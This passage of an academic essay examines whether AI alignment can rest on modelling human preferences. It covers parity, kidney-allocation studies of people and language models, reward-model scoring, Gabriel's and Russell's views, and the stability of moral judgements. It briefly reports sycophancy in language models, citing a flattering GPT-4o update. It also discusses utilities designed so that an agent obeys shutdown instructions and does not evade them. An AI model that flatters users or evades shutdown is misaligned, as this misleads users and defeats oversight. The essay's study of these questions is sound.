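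John Broome and others explain the examples by vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for some there is no definite answer, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. "At least as good as" may have borderline cases too. If so, it is neither true nor false that the law career is better, and the small-improvement argument fails because "not definitely better" does not imply "not better". An advantage of this explanation is that it relies only on vagueness, which everyone already accepts. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability are incompatible, but his argument depends on a principle about comparatives to which critics have offered many counterexamples. Chang objects that if vagueness fully explained these cases, the woman could reasonably settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard.

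Chang's own explanation is that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang imagines a series of sculptors leading from the bad one up to Michelangelo in small steps. She argues that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap. In his view, the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable".

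The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in a way that is easier to apply. X is better than Y if reason requires people to prefer X. The two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. On this account, two people can have opposite preferences about emigrating without either making a mistake.

What an assistant should do depends on which explanation is right. If the woman lacks information, the assistant can help her find it, perhaps by suggesting a month at a law firm. If the careers are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, more research won't produce an answer that she is required to accept, and the assistant would mislead her by presenting one. The assistant can't tell from her hesitation alone which case she is in.

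### Values people refuse to trade

People refuse to trade a protected or sacred value for ordinary goods. Chang notes that defenders of incommensurability often point to human life, free speech and love, which seem to have a different status from pleasure or economic efficiency. If a single unit measured every value, a parent could calculate how many beach holidays would make up for losing a child.

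People can refuse a trade without having a gap in their ranking. Someone who would not accept any sum of money for a friend's life may rank the life above every sum. The philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping", meaning that any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. A person whose values work this way can rank every pair of options, although her ranking may violate continuity, as an absolute prohibition on murder does. She may have a gap when two protected values conflict, for example when she can save only one of two friends. People also refuse trades for reasons that have little to do with ranking. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites moral psychology research that found people often don't want to "play god" and would rather someone else took responsibility.

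When one consideration trumps the others, the chooser picks the option that does better on it, whatever else is at stake. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the choices of people and language models.

### Who gets the kidney?

In the study's hypothetical scenarios, two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who doesn't receive it will probably die within a year. One experiment used eight patient profiles, combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). The researchers had data from 289 people who compared all 28 pairs of profiles. They gave the same pairs to nine language models, 30 times each.

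People and models agreed on the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked profiles. Among the profiles in between, people generally gave more weight to youth than to light drinking, while five of the models did the opposite, though one did so only narrowly. People also made exceptions, and might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models ranked every younger patient above every older one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker.

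These rankings resemble trumping, but the models did not always follow them. If a model always chose the younger patient, each younger profile would win at least four of its seven contests, or 57%. The lowest win rate for a younger profile was 53% for one DeepSeek model and 54% for the other. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also changed their priorities with the set-up, favouring light drinkers when they could see their earlier answers but putting age strictly first when they could not. It is doubtful whether a priority that changes with the chat history is a value.

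Another experiment compared the answers of 150 people with 30 answers per question from each model, using scenarios that an earlier team had designed to divide opinion. When one patient was better in every respect, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient most people rejected. The models often chose against a patient who had committed serious crimes even if that patient had dependent children or drank lightly, whereas people were willing to let those factors outweigh the crimes.

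### Tossing a coin

Dickerson and colleagues added a coin-toss option to an earlier set of scenarios to measure indecision. The patients in these scenarios differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. McElfresh and colleagues had created the scenarios and put 15 of them to two groups. One group could toss a coin and the other had to choose.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin tosses |
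|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed (62 people) | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |

The language models very rarely chose to toss a coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but the models still rarely chose them. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

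Indifference doesn't explain the coin tosses well. If people who tossed a coin had no leaning, forcing them to choose should have split their votes evenly and given the less popular patient about 23% of the total. The actual share was 17%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin tosses would have become votes for the more popular patient.

The coin tosses are not clear evidence of gaps in people's rankings either. In one of McElfresh and colleagues' examples, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most toss a coin when that is an option. No values conflict here, so a more natural explanation is that people think a difference of one drink a week shouldn't decide who lives.

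In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to the answers of 106 people, using 20 answers from each person for fitting and 20 for testing. The best fit for 29 people was a model in which they toss a coin when the patients are too close in overall value. For 22 people, it was a model in which they toss a coin when both patients seem highly deserving. The model closest to incommensurability, in which people choose only if one patient is sufficiently better in every respect, was not the best fit for anyone. This is a very demanding version of the idea, and a milder one might fit better. A neural network, which does not explain indecision, was the best fit for 30 people.

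### What fine-tuning changed

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models, training them further on a small set of decisions from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained on each person's first 30 decisions and tested on the last 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy when people had to choose, and from 45% to 66% when they could toss a coin. Simple classifiers trained only on the kidney data did about as well.

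None of the four models tossed a coin before fine-tuning, but afterwards they often did. More than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. If people tossed a coin about 30% of the time, as in the smaller study, about 70% of a model's tosses would be wrong if it tossed at random. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned that people are sometimes indecisive, but little about when they are.

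### What forced choices teach a reward model

Most preference datasets for language models don't let people opt for a coin flip when they can't rank two responses. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system learning from her choices. She may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the system will treat the reversal as a mistake.

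The Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores, cannot represent the small-improvement pattern. Suppose people split evenly between the law career and the music career, and also between the better-paid law career and the music career, but 95% choose the better-paid law career over the original. The even splits imply that all three careers have the same score, while the 95% implies a gap of about 3 points between the two law careers. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores put the better-paid law career about 0.66 points above music and the original about 0.66 below it. The model then predicts that 66% of people will choose the better-paid law career over music and 79% will choose it over the original, but the actual figures are 50% and 95%.

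An assistant trained to maximise these scores would recommend the better-paid law career every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that treats one option as best may steer people towards particular careers, or a society towards particular institutions, before people have formed a preference between the alternatives.

### Can others exploit incomplete preferences?

Decision theorists traditionally reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be led into a sure loss. Suppose the woman holds the better-paid law offer. Someone offers to swap it for the music career and, since she doesn't rank either above the other, she accepts. Someone then offers to swap the music career for the original law career, and she accepts again for the same reason. She now has the law career she started with, but earns £1,000 a year less.

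As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives an argument of this type for completeness, then uses completeness to defend the other conditions of expected utility theory. Elliott Thornley (2023) replies that the agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid law career, the woman refuses the original one and stays with music. Sami Petersen (2023) turns this idea into a formal choice rule and shows that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from such schemes.

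The rule requires the agent to remember what it has given up and makes its choices depend on that history. After giving up the better-paid law career, the woman acts as if she preferred music to the original law career. If she had instead given up a better-paid music career for the original law career, the rule would make her refuse the original music career. No single ranking would explain her choices in both histories, though a defender of completeness might say that she has a ranking once she has given up the better-paid law career.

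Gaps in her preferences can also make her miss opportunities. Suppose she holds the original law offer and will move only to something she prefers. She turns down a swap to music, so she never gets the next offer, to swap music for the better-paid law career. She could avoid this by comparing whole plans in advance, because accepting both swaps leads to a career she prefers to the one she has.

These replies show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without accepting sure losses, provided it remembers its past choices and looks ahead. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled to produce a coherent, complete ranking. The woman's preferences meet this condition, since a ranking could put music above, between or below the two law careers.

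### Acting without a ranking

An agent still has to act when it cannot rank its options. A hospital has to give a donated kidney to someone before it spoils, and an assistant that declines to answer a question about emigrating has also made a choice, which may leave the user worse off. A model that leaves some options unranked therefore needs a separate rule for choosing between them.

A common first step is to rule out any option that is worse than another available one. This excludes the original law career when the better-paid one is available, but leaves the better-paid law career and music. The agent might then ask the person to decide, choose at random or fall back on a default. Asking makes sense when the decision belongs to one person who has time to think about it. Choosing at random may be fair between two patients, but it would be an odd way to advise someone about a career.

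Defaults need particular care in systems with many users. If an assistant always picks the option with the higher salary when users cannot rank their options, it will push many people in the same direction, although none of them prefers that option. Choosing at random would avoid this, but the assistant should still tell users that it found no reason to favour the option it picked.

### Vectors, intervals and priorities

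The agent has to notice gaps before it can apply a rule for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several representations that let the agent detect gaps, including vectors of scores and interval-valued utilities. The choice about emigrating shows how they differ. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 3 for security, and leaving scores 3 for freedom and 8 for security. A small welfare payment would raise the security score of staying to 4.

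| Representation | Stay or leave? | Stay with payment, or leave? | Stay with payment, or without? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility, equal weights | Indifferent (5.5 each) | Stay (6 against 5.5) | With payment (6 against 5.5) |
| Vector | No ranking: (8, 3) and (3, 8) | No ranking: (8, 4) and (3, 8) | With payment: (8, 4) beats (8, 3) |
| Interval, freedom weighted 30% to 70% | No ranking (both 4.5 to 6.5) | No ranking (5.2 to 6.8 and 4.5 to 6.5) | No ranking (5.2 to 6.8 and 4.5 to 6.5) |
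| Lexicographic, freedom first | Stay (8 against 3) | Stay (8 against 3) | With payment (freedom tied, then 4 against 3) |

A vector keeps a separate score for each value. One option ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Rabinowicz observes that vectors might represent relationships that single numbers cannot. Here they reproduce the small-improvement pattern exactly. Multi-objective learning trains agents on scores of this kind. But vectors leave too many pairs unranked. If scores are independent and random, one of two options will beat the other on every value half the time when there are two values, but only about once in 500 comparisons when there are ten.

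An interval gives each option a range of utilities, which here comes from uncertainty about how much freedom should count. Under the simplest rule, one option ranks above another only if its lowest utility exceeds the other's highest. This rule fails to rank staying with the payment above staying without it, although the payment is an improvement at every weight in the range. The two intervals overlap, and they don't show that the same weight applies to both options. A modeller can avoid this problem by keeping the range of weights and ranking one option above another only if it has higher utility at every weight. Staying with the payment then ranks above staying without it, but neither ranks above leaving.

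Keeping a range of weights also ranks some pairs that vectors leave open. A third country that scored 7 for freedom and 8 for security would beat staying without the payment at every weight from 30% to 70%, even though its freedom score is one point lower. Someone still has to choose the range. If it is too narrow, it hides real gaps in the ranking, and if it runs from 0% to 100%, it leaves almost as many pairs unranked as the vector does.

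A lexicographic ranking compares options on the most important value first and uses the next value only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. In the example below, it leaves no options unranked, but it makes the priority explicit, which suits protected values. Benavoli and colleagues propose it for shutdown instructions. Suppose options are scored on obedience and then work completed, so that obeying the instruction scores (1, 0) and evading it scores (0, 1,000). Obeying wins, and would still win if evading let the agent complete a million units of work. No finite penalty for evasion could guarantee this, because enough work would outweigh it.

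The same strictness makes lexicographic rankings a poor model of most values. With freedom first, a country with 8 for freedom and 0 for security would beat one with 7.9 and 10. If the top value is avoiding a harm, the agent is in the same position as the ambulance driver with an infinite penalty for killing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a less rigid alternative, which keeps some values within a set range and maximises the others. An agent might require a freedom score of at least 5 and then choose the most secure country that qualifies. Staying would beat leaving, which scores only 3 for freedom, but the third country, with 7 and 8, would beat both.

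## Whether satisfying preferences is the same as acting well

An assistant could act badly by following a complete and accurate record of a person's preferences, even one that includes the pairs of options she cannot rank, because the record would not show which preferences deserve any weight. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that studying what people choose or believe cannot by itself establish what a machine ought to do, because people can be mistaken. He identifies three kinds of preference that make poor guides: those that harm the person who has them, those about how other people should live, and those that people have adapted to hardship.

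### Preferences that harm their holder

According to Gabriel, people may prefer something harmful because they don't know its effects, are addicted, heavily discount the future, or want to hurt themselves. Better information helps mainly with ignorance. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes a man with pneumonia who asks for a medicine that won't work instead of one that would. The man wants to recover, so a doctor who corrects his mistake is serving a preference he already has.

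Discounting is harder to correct. In one common model, a reward D days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + kD, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, someone who can have €10 today or €15 tomorrow takes the €10, because the €15 is worth only €7.50 to them now. If the same amounts are 30 and 31 days away, they prefer to wait for the €15. An assistant that recorded both choices could not tell from the record which one it should help the person act on.

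Harsanyi's test case is drug addiction. An addict may want to stop because the drug threatens his health, work and family, and want to continue because he enjoys it and dreads withdrawal. For Harsanyi, his real preference is the one he reaches after careful reflection. If he decides to stop and seeks medical help, he really prefers to stop, even if he keeps giving in. If he decides to continue, Harsanyi accepts that as his real preference too. Harsanyi also mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather be in torment than unable to think clearly. A machine designed only to minimise pain would have overridden that choice.

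### Preferences about other people

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, imagine a man who may not want to read a book but wants even more strongly that a particular woman not read it. Suppose his wish to stop her has a strength of 6 and her wish to read it has a strength of 5. A machine that compared only the strengths would keep the book from her. Sen and Williams argue that what she reads is a matter for her, so the strength of his wish doesn't determine its moral importance. Gabriel makes a similar point about people's views on the sexuality and private lives of others, which can restrict someone's freedom even when they aren't malicious.

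Other preferences are malicious. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, asks why a preference-maximiser wouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators wanted to watch. If each victim's wish to live counted 10,000 times as much as one spectator's wish to watch, a crowd of 50,000 would still outweigh four victims. A higher ratio would only require a bigger crowd. Tasioulas thinks people have rights that no number of such preferences can override.

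The problem can arise with a single user. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva describes a hypothetical "BFF app", an assistant that learns its user's values and acts on them as a best friend might. If the user hates other people, the app becomes more dangerous to them as it understands him better. The post concludes that such an app would have to know when to refuse.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

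Jon Elster's essay in Sen and Williams's collection starts from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If only preferences matter, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm because he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust to what is possible for them without their intending it.

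Suppose a careers assistant serves a town where no woman has ever become an engineer, and the girls there show no interest in engineering. If the assistant follows their preferences, it will never mention engineering. Even if it models those preferences accurately, it will help keep women there out of engineering. Gabriel warns that a system that responds to adapted preferences may act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

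However, it would be insulting to dismiss the preferences of everyone who is content with little. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from the results of several similar processes.

| Process | Example | How it differs from sour grapes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A farm worker moves to the city and discovers that he likes it | Moving back does not by itself reverse the change |
| Character planning | A woman deliberately learns to enjoy what she has | She intends the change, and usually values what she has more instead of belittling what she lacks |
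| Precommitment | A couple marries so that neither will leave on a whim | The preference leads to the restriction, not the reverse |
| Manipulation | Rulers deliberately teach their subjects to want little | Other people bring about the change |
| Wishful thinking | A man who misses a promotion decides that his bosses fear his ability | He misjudges the facts, not the value of the job |

These processes can lead to identical preferences, so an observer needs to know how the preferences arose. Elster tentatively suggests a test under which someone whose options change may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she was indifferent between, but should not reverse a strict preference. His example is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once he is in the camp and can no longer be a civilian, he comes to prefer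 being a guard to being either a prisoner or a civilian. His preference between prisoner and guard has reversed, so it fails the test.

The test requires rankings from before and after the change, and a dataset from a single period doesn't contain both. The girls in the town have never had the wider choice, so there is no earlier ranking to compare with. Learning can also reverse a preference, so a failed test would not prove that the preference was adaptive.

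Measuring satisfaction instead would not solve the problem. Elster cites a classic study of American soldiers, which found that they were more frustrated about promotion in the services where their chances of it were better. The usual explanation is that good prospects raise expectations too far. Elster suggests instead that a real chance of promotion freed soldiers from the belief that it wasn't worth wanting. If he is right, a machine could reduce their frustration by taking the opportunities away.

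Gabriel explains that work on human development measures welfare differently, by people's ability to exercise certain core capabilities. He cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for evidence that such measures have won some support across cultures. By this standard, a girl without schooling is worse off whether or not she wants to go to school. The measure avoids relying on adapted preferences, but someone has to decide which capabilities count.

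### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel compares six things an AI system could follow. To see how they differ, suppose a man who bets online every night tells his assistant to win back his losses by betting his sister's savings, which he can access.

| Target | What the system follows | What the assistant might do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Bet the sister's savings | It may take people too literally |
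| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Look for a safer way to recover the money | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows he prefers | Offer him more bets | Preferences can be harmful, malicious or adapted |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Stop betting, if knowing the odds would change his mind | Rational, informed people can still have bad aims |
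| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Block the betting site, but perhaps use the savings to pay his debts | What is good for him may wrong someone else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Leave the savings alone and tell him why | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

Gabriel illustrates literalism with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and with an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that understood intentions would avoid such mistakes, but it would need to know a great deal about language and culture. A system can observe revealed preferences and respond to them in real time, but behaviour is hard to interpret and gives little evidence about rare situations such as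 emergencies, where a mistake could matter most.

Gabriel sees more merit in interests, partly because people disagree less about the main elements of well-being, such as health, security and education, than about which aims are rational. But he favours values, or principles based on them, because they can combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle would let people direct the assistant as they liked unless this harmed someone else. Principles can also protect rights, animals and people not yet born, even when this doesn't benefit the user.

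The phrase "as defined by the individual or society" is a weak point in this solution. Gabriel accepts that a machine would in practice follow people's beliefs about value, not value itself, and says that following a community's moral beliefs would limit malicious goals "in many cases". But a community can believe in something cruel, so replacing preferences with values helps only if people can criticise the values too.

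### Russell's broad definition

Defenders of preferences can reply that these objections define preferences too narrowly. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines people's objectives as their preferences among lotteries over complete futures, or gambles over everything that will ever happen. His book *Human Compatible* describes preferences as "all-encompassing" and includes anything a person might care about. On this definition, a woman's preferences cover whether her assistant lies on her behalf and whether strangers go hungry. They can also include the commitments that Sen distinguished from self-interest.

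A reader's comment on the Duck of Minerva post develops this defence by arguing that people's preferences include the well-being of others, except in cases of extreme narcissism. An assistant that ignored how its actions affected the community would therefore do things its own user found unacceptable. By this account, if the gambler cares about his sister, his assistant should leave the savings alone for that reason.

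In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell's reasons for avoiding the word "values". Russell wants machines to bring people the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race, and he thinks installing a set of values would be dangerous because a mistake could be catastrophic. He would instead have machines predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain. He adds that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe for humanity.

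This is a good argument for what Gabriel calls a minimalist conception of alignment, which aims to avoid unsafe outcomes. It is less convincing as an account of acting well. If an assistant spends a woman's savings on her brother's bets, she has reason to complain even though the outcome doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

The broad definition also covers malicious preferences, since a sadist's preferences among complete futures include a preference for other people's suffering. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states the aim that technology respond to human values and needs "whatever they are". But when Gardels raised the diversity of moral outlooks, Russell replied that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious belief that requires killing them. That limits the weight of a preference, however sincere or strong it is. Slides from a 2019 talk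 by Russell (Future of Life Institute, 2019) propose to "zero out" preferences based on sadism, pride or envy, though he still counts such preferences as an open problem.

### Preferences under ideal conditions

Harsanyi offers a more detailed defence in his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection. He distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which appear in behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. In his view, only true preferences should count when society decides what to promote. The standard still seems to come from the person, because a gambler's assistant would be following what the gambler would decide in better conditions.

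But someone has to interpret those conditions. A film of a slaughterhouse might change what a man wants for dinner, and people could disagree about whether the film gives him a relevant fact or simply disgusts him. Harsanyi's later paper adds that preferences must be genuine, which rules out compulsive hand-washing and tastes that people have talked themselves into because they seem fashionable.

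Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that excluding choices people make rashly or in strong excitement makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The theory measures how much people want things partly by the risks they take to get them. If rash choices are excluded, someone else has to decide which risks a person really wanted to take.

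Harsanyi could answer that he is relying on standards of good reasoning, not moral standards. A court can ask whether a man was sober when he signed a contract without asking whether the contract was moral. This is a reasonable answer, but standards of reasoning don't exclude bad aims, since a sadist can be calm and well informed. As Gabriel points out, David Hume thought that full information and sound reasoning about means were compatible with any aim.

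Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that reason also applies to aims. Gabriel gives the example of a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, even though this damages his health and relationships. On this view, he is irrational even if he makes no mistake about the facts. A theory of this kind could exclude sadism, but only because some aims count as worthless under it, whatever people prefer. Philosophers who accept such a theory also disagree about which aims reason requires.

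### Excluding malice

Harsanyi agrees that antisocial preferences may be true preferences, so he excludes them separately. He argues that moral obligations rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. A sadist remains a member of the moral community, but his sadistic preferences don't count when the community decides what to promote.

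A modeller could write the exclusion as a formula by splitting a person's utility into two parts:

U = own welfare + w × other person's welfare

A sadist gives a negative weight, w, to what his neighbour has. Suppose w is −0.5, and he can choose between an outcome in which they each have 5 and one in which he has 4 and his neighbour has nothing. The first gives him a utility of 2.5 and the second gives him 4, so he would accept a loss to hurt his neighbour. If the modeller sets w to zero, the utilities become 5 and 4, and he prefers the first outcome, so the modeller can remove the spite without listing forbidden acts.

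Excluding malicious or envious preferences requires a measure of welfare that doesn't simply add up everything people want, and it can exclude the wrong preferences. A woman who wants her attacker in prison wants him to be worse off, but few people would call this malicious. A worker who resents a colleague's higher pay may be envious, or may have noticed that the company pays women less for the same work. Harsanyi excludes both envy and resentment, but telling them apart from a justified complaint requires some view about fairness.

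The formula also counts some preferences that it perhaps should exclude. A believer who wants the law to separate a gay couple for the good of their souls gives the couple's welfare a positive weight. A thief who is indifferent to his victims gives their welfare no weight, so the formula leaves his preferences as they are. Harsanyi acknowledged that ethics lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate and said that finding one would be a major advance.

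### Where the standard comes from

Harsanyi acknowledges that excluding malice therefore depends on a moral commitment to sympathy, which not everyone has. He believes rational argument can establish only conditional claims, such as what people should do if they want to act in ways an impartial, sympathetic observer would approve of. He also thinks some duties lie outside his theory, above all intellectual honesty, which requires people to accept the truth whether or not this benefits society.

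Harsanyi defends the preference standard on the grounds that any other standard would have to come from someone too. He rejects the philosopher G. E. Moore's proposal to promote mental states of "intrinsic worth", such as the appreciation of art, because he doesn't see how anyone could prove that people ought to want only these if they in fact want other things as well. He argues that the ultimate criterion for what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants. A company that trains an assistant on a list of objective values is in practice training it on the values of whoever wrote the list, and the users may have had no say.

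This is a serious warning about power, but it doesn't show that all standards are preferences. A proof in geometry also comes from someone, but its validity doesn't depend on what its author wants. Moral claims may be less certain than proofs, but people still treat them as claims that can be wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that something is valuable if it makes sense for people to value it, and that people work out what it makes sense to value by giving one another reasons. Tasioulas likewise holds that ethics involves reflecting on what our preferences should be, so it can't treat existing preferences as the final test of value. He complains that such reflection appears only in the last few pages of Russell's book.

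Suppose a landlord ranks applicants from one ethnic group below the others. If he simply dislikes them, the ranking accurately reflects his dislike, and there is nothing to refute. If he says the ranking is fair because they pay their rent late, other people can check his claim. They might show him that tenants from that group pay on time, or that he overlooks late payment by everyone else. An assistant that stores only the ranking will reproduce it in either case, but if it also stores the reason, it can detect when the reason doesn't justify the ranking.

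Defenders of preferences can accept much of this. If a preference is a total judgement, as Hausman recommends, it can rest on a mistake and people can argue about it. The objection is therefore much stronger against systems that learn from clicks and choices than against Harsanyi's true preferences. But the objection still affects what a system should store, because a record of which option someone prefers doesn't include the reasons for preferring it. Li describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues (2025) to represent values together with their justifications. They warn that without justifications, a system may adopt norms that came from manipulation, addiction or unequal power.

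Sen and Williams consider a compromise in which something matters only if somebody wants it, but how much it matters doesn't depend on how strongly they want it. This would let the woman's wish to read a book outweigh the man's stronger wish to stop her. However, something very valuable would then become worthless as soon as the last person with even a faint desire for it lost that desire. They also mention the view that something can be valuable even if nobody wants it. For example, people under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom.

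### When people approve of flattery

Evidence on sycophancy shows that, in ordinary use, people can approve of replies that don't serve other things they value, even when nobody means harm. Early users seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise.

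Defenders of informed preferences can explain both results by saying that people would not have approved if they had known the effects, which makes flattery like the wrong medicine for pneumonia. This explanation is plausible, but some people might still choose flattery after learning its effects. Saying that their choice would be bad for them, or for the people they had quarrelled with, requires a view about when someone owes an apology.

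In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) draw on earlier research to explain why ratings favour flattery. People reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when the correction threatens their identity, status or existing beliefs. Hiring annotators doesn't remove the problem, because annotators who lack the expertise to judge an answer tend to rely on its fluency, confidence and length. Kazeev and Phan add that AI companies train on these ratings and then treat the resulting sycophancy as a defect. The companies are evidently using some standard other than the ratings.

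### Aligning AI with aspirations

Kazeev and Phan want developers to make that standard explicit. They argue that AI should follow "the values we aspire to rather than the preferences we reveal". In their proposal, the system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how it may do so. The system can always satisfy these constraints by refusing, so it refuses when no helpful answer would satisfy them.

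They choose these four standards because each has a test that doesn't depend on approval. Developers can compare forecasts with what happened and judge business advice by whether the business succeeds. They can test honesty by checking whether the confidence a model expresses matches the probabilities it calculates internally, and lawfulness by checking whether rules apply predictably and equally to everyone. The system may adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation, but not to a local tolerance for bribery.

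Kazeev and Phan argue that honesty has to be a constraint because a system that pursued only good outcomes would learn to lie. For example, it might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They regard this as the counterpart of sycophancy, which is deception in pursuit of approval rather than results. In practice, they accept some compromise. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting one, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial.

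Some of their evidence against ordinary preferences is weaker than they suggest. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. People who agree may be complaining about corruption rather than supporting it. Other figures they cite do concern moral approval, such as an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

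Kazeev and Phan concede that their choice of standards belongs to a particular tradition, but reply that each standard can still be checked against something outside popular opinion. This is true of the tests, but a test that shows whether a forecast was accurate can't show that accuracy should take priority over comfort. To justify that priority, Kazeev and Phan appeal partly to what people want from AI when they think about it carefully, which is close to Harsanyi's idea of a true preference.

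Their proposal also does little to prevent malice that is legal. An office worker might ask an assistant to help him humiliate a colleague by reminding everyone of a real embarrassing incident. The message could be accurate, honest and legal, and because the user's goal determines what counts as success, a competent assistant would make it as humiliating as possible. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain. Those limits would have to come from another moral standard, because the message violates none of the four.

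## Whether moral values are stable enough to model

The case for modelling values is strongest if values are more stable than the preferences they produce. A machine that had learned a person's values could then rely on them when her preferences shifted with the wording of a question or the options offered. Dietrich and List's weighing relation similarly stays fixed while salience changes. If values change as easily as preferences, a model of values will go out of date as fast as a model of preferences.

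### The same question a week later

If stable values guide people's moral judgements, people should at least judge the same case the same way twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) with 288 people, nearly all of them British. Participants judged six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then judged them again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from approval to disapproval or the other way. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the scale.

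People may change their minds for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in a third round, using answers from 241 people. A change of mind based on reasons should usually last, but participants who had changed a rating once were more likely to change again. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

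*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used choices closer to those an AI system might learn from. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 people signed up for ten sessions over two weeks, and the researchers analysed the responses of the 52 who answered at least half the questions. Each session contained 60 choices. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order.

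On three pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. These figures may make answers look more stable than they were, because departures from a person's own majority answer can't exceed 50%. Two answers picked at random from the same person about the same controversial pair would have differed roughly one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

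Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, so haste does not explain the changes. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

A person whose values never changed could produce the same pattern. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who has always scored one patient 1.8 points above another will still choose the lower-scored patient 14% of the time. The results on controversial pairs therefore don't show that values are unstable, but they do create a practical problem, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. Close calls are the most informative choices for working out how much weight a person gives each consideration, but people also make them least consistently.

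### Drift or noise

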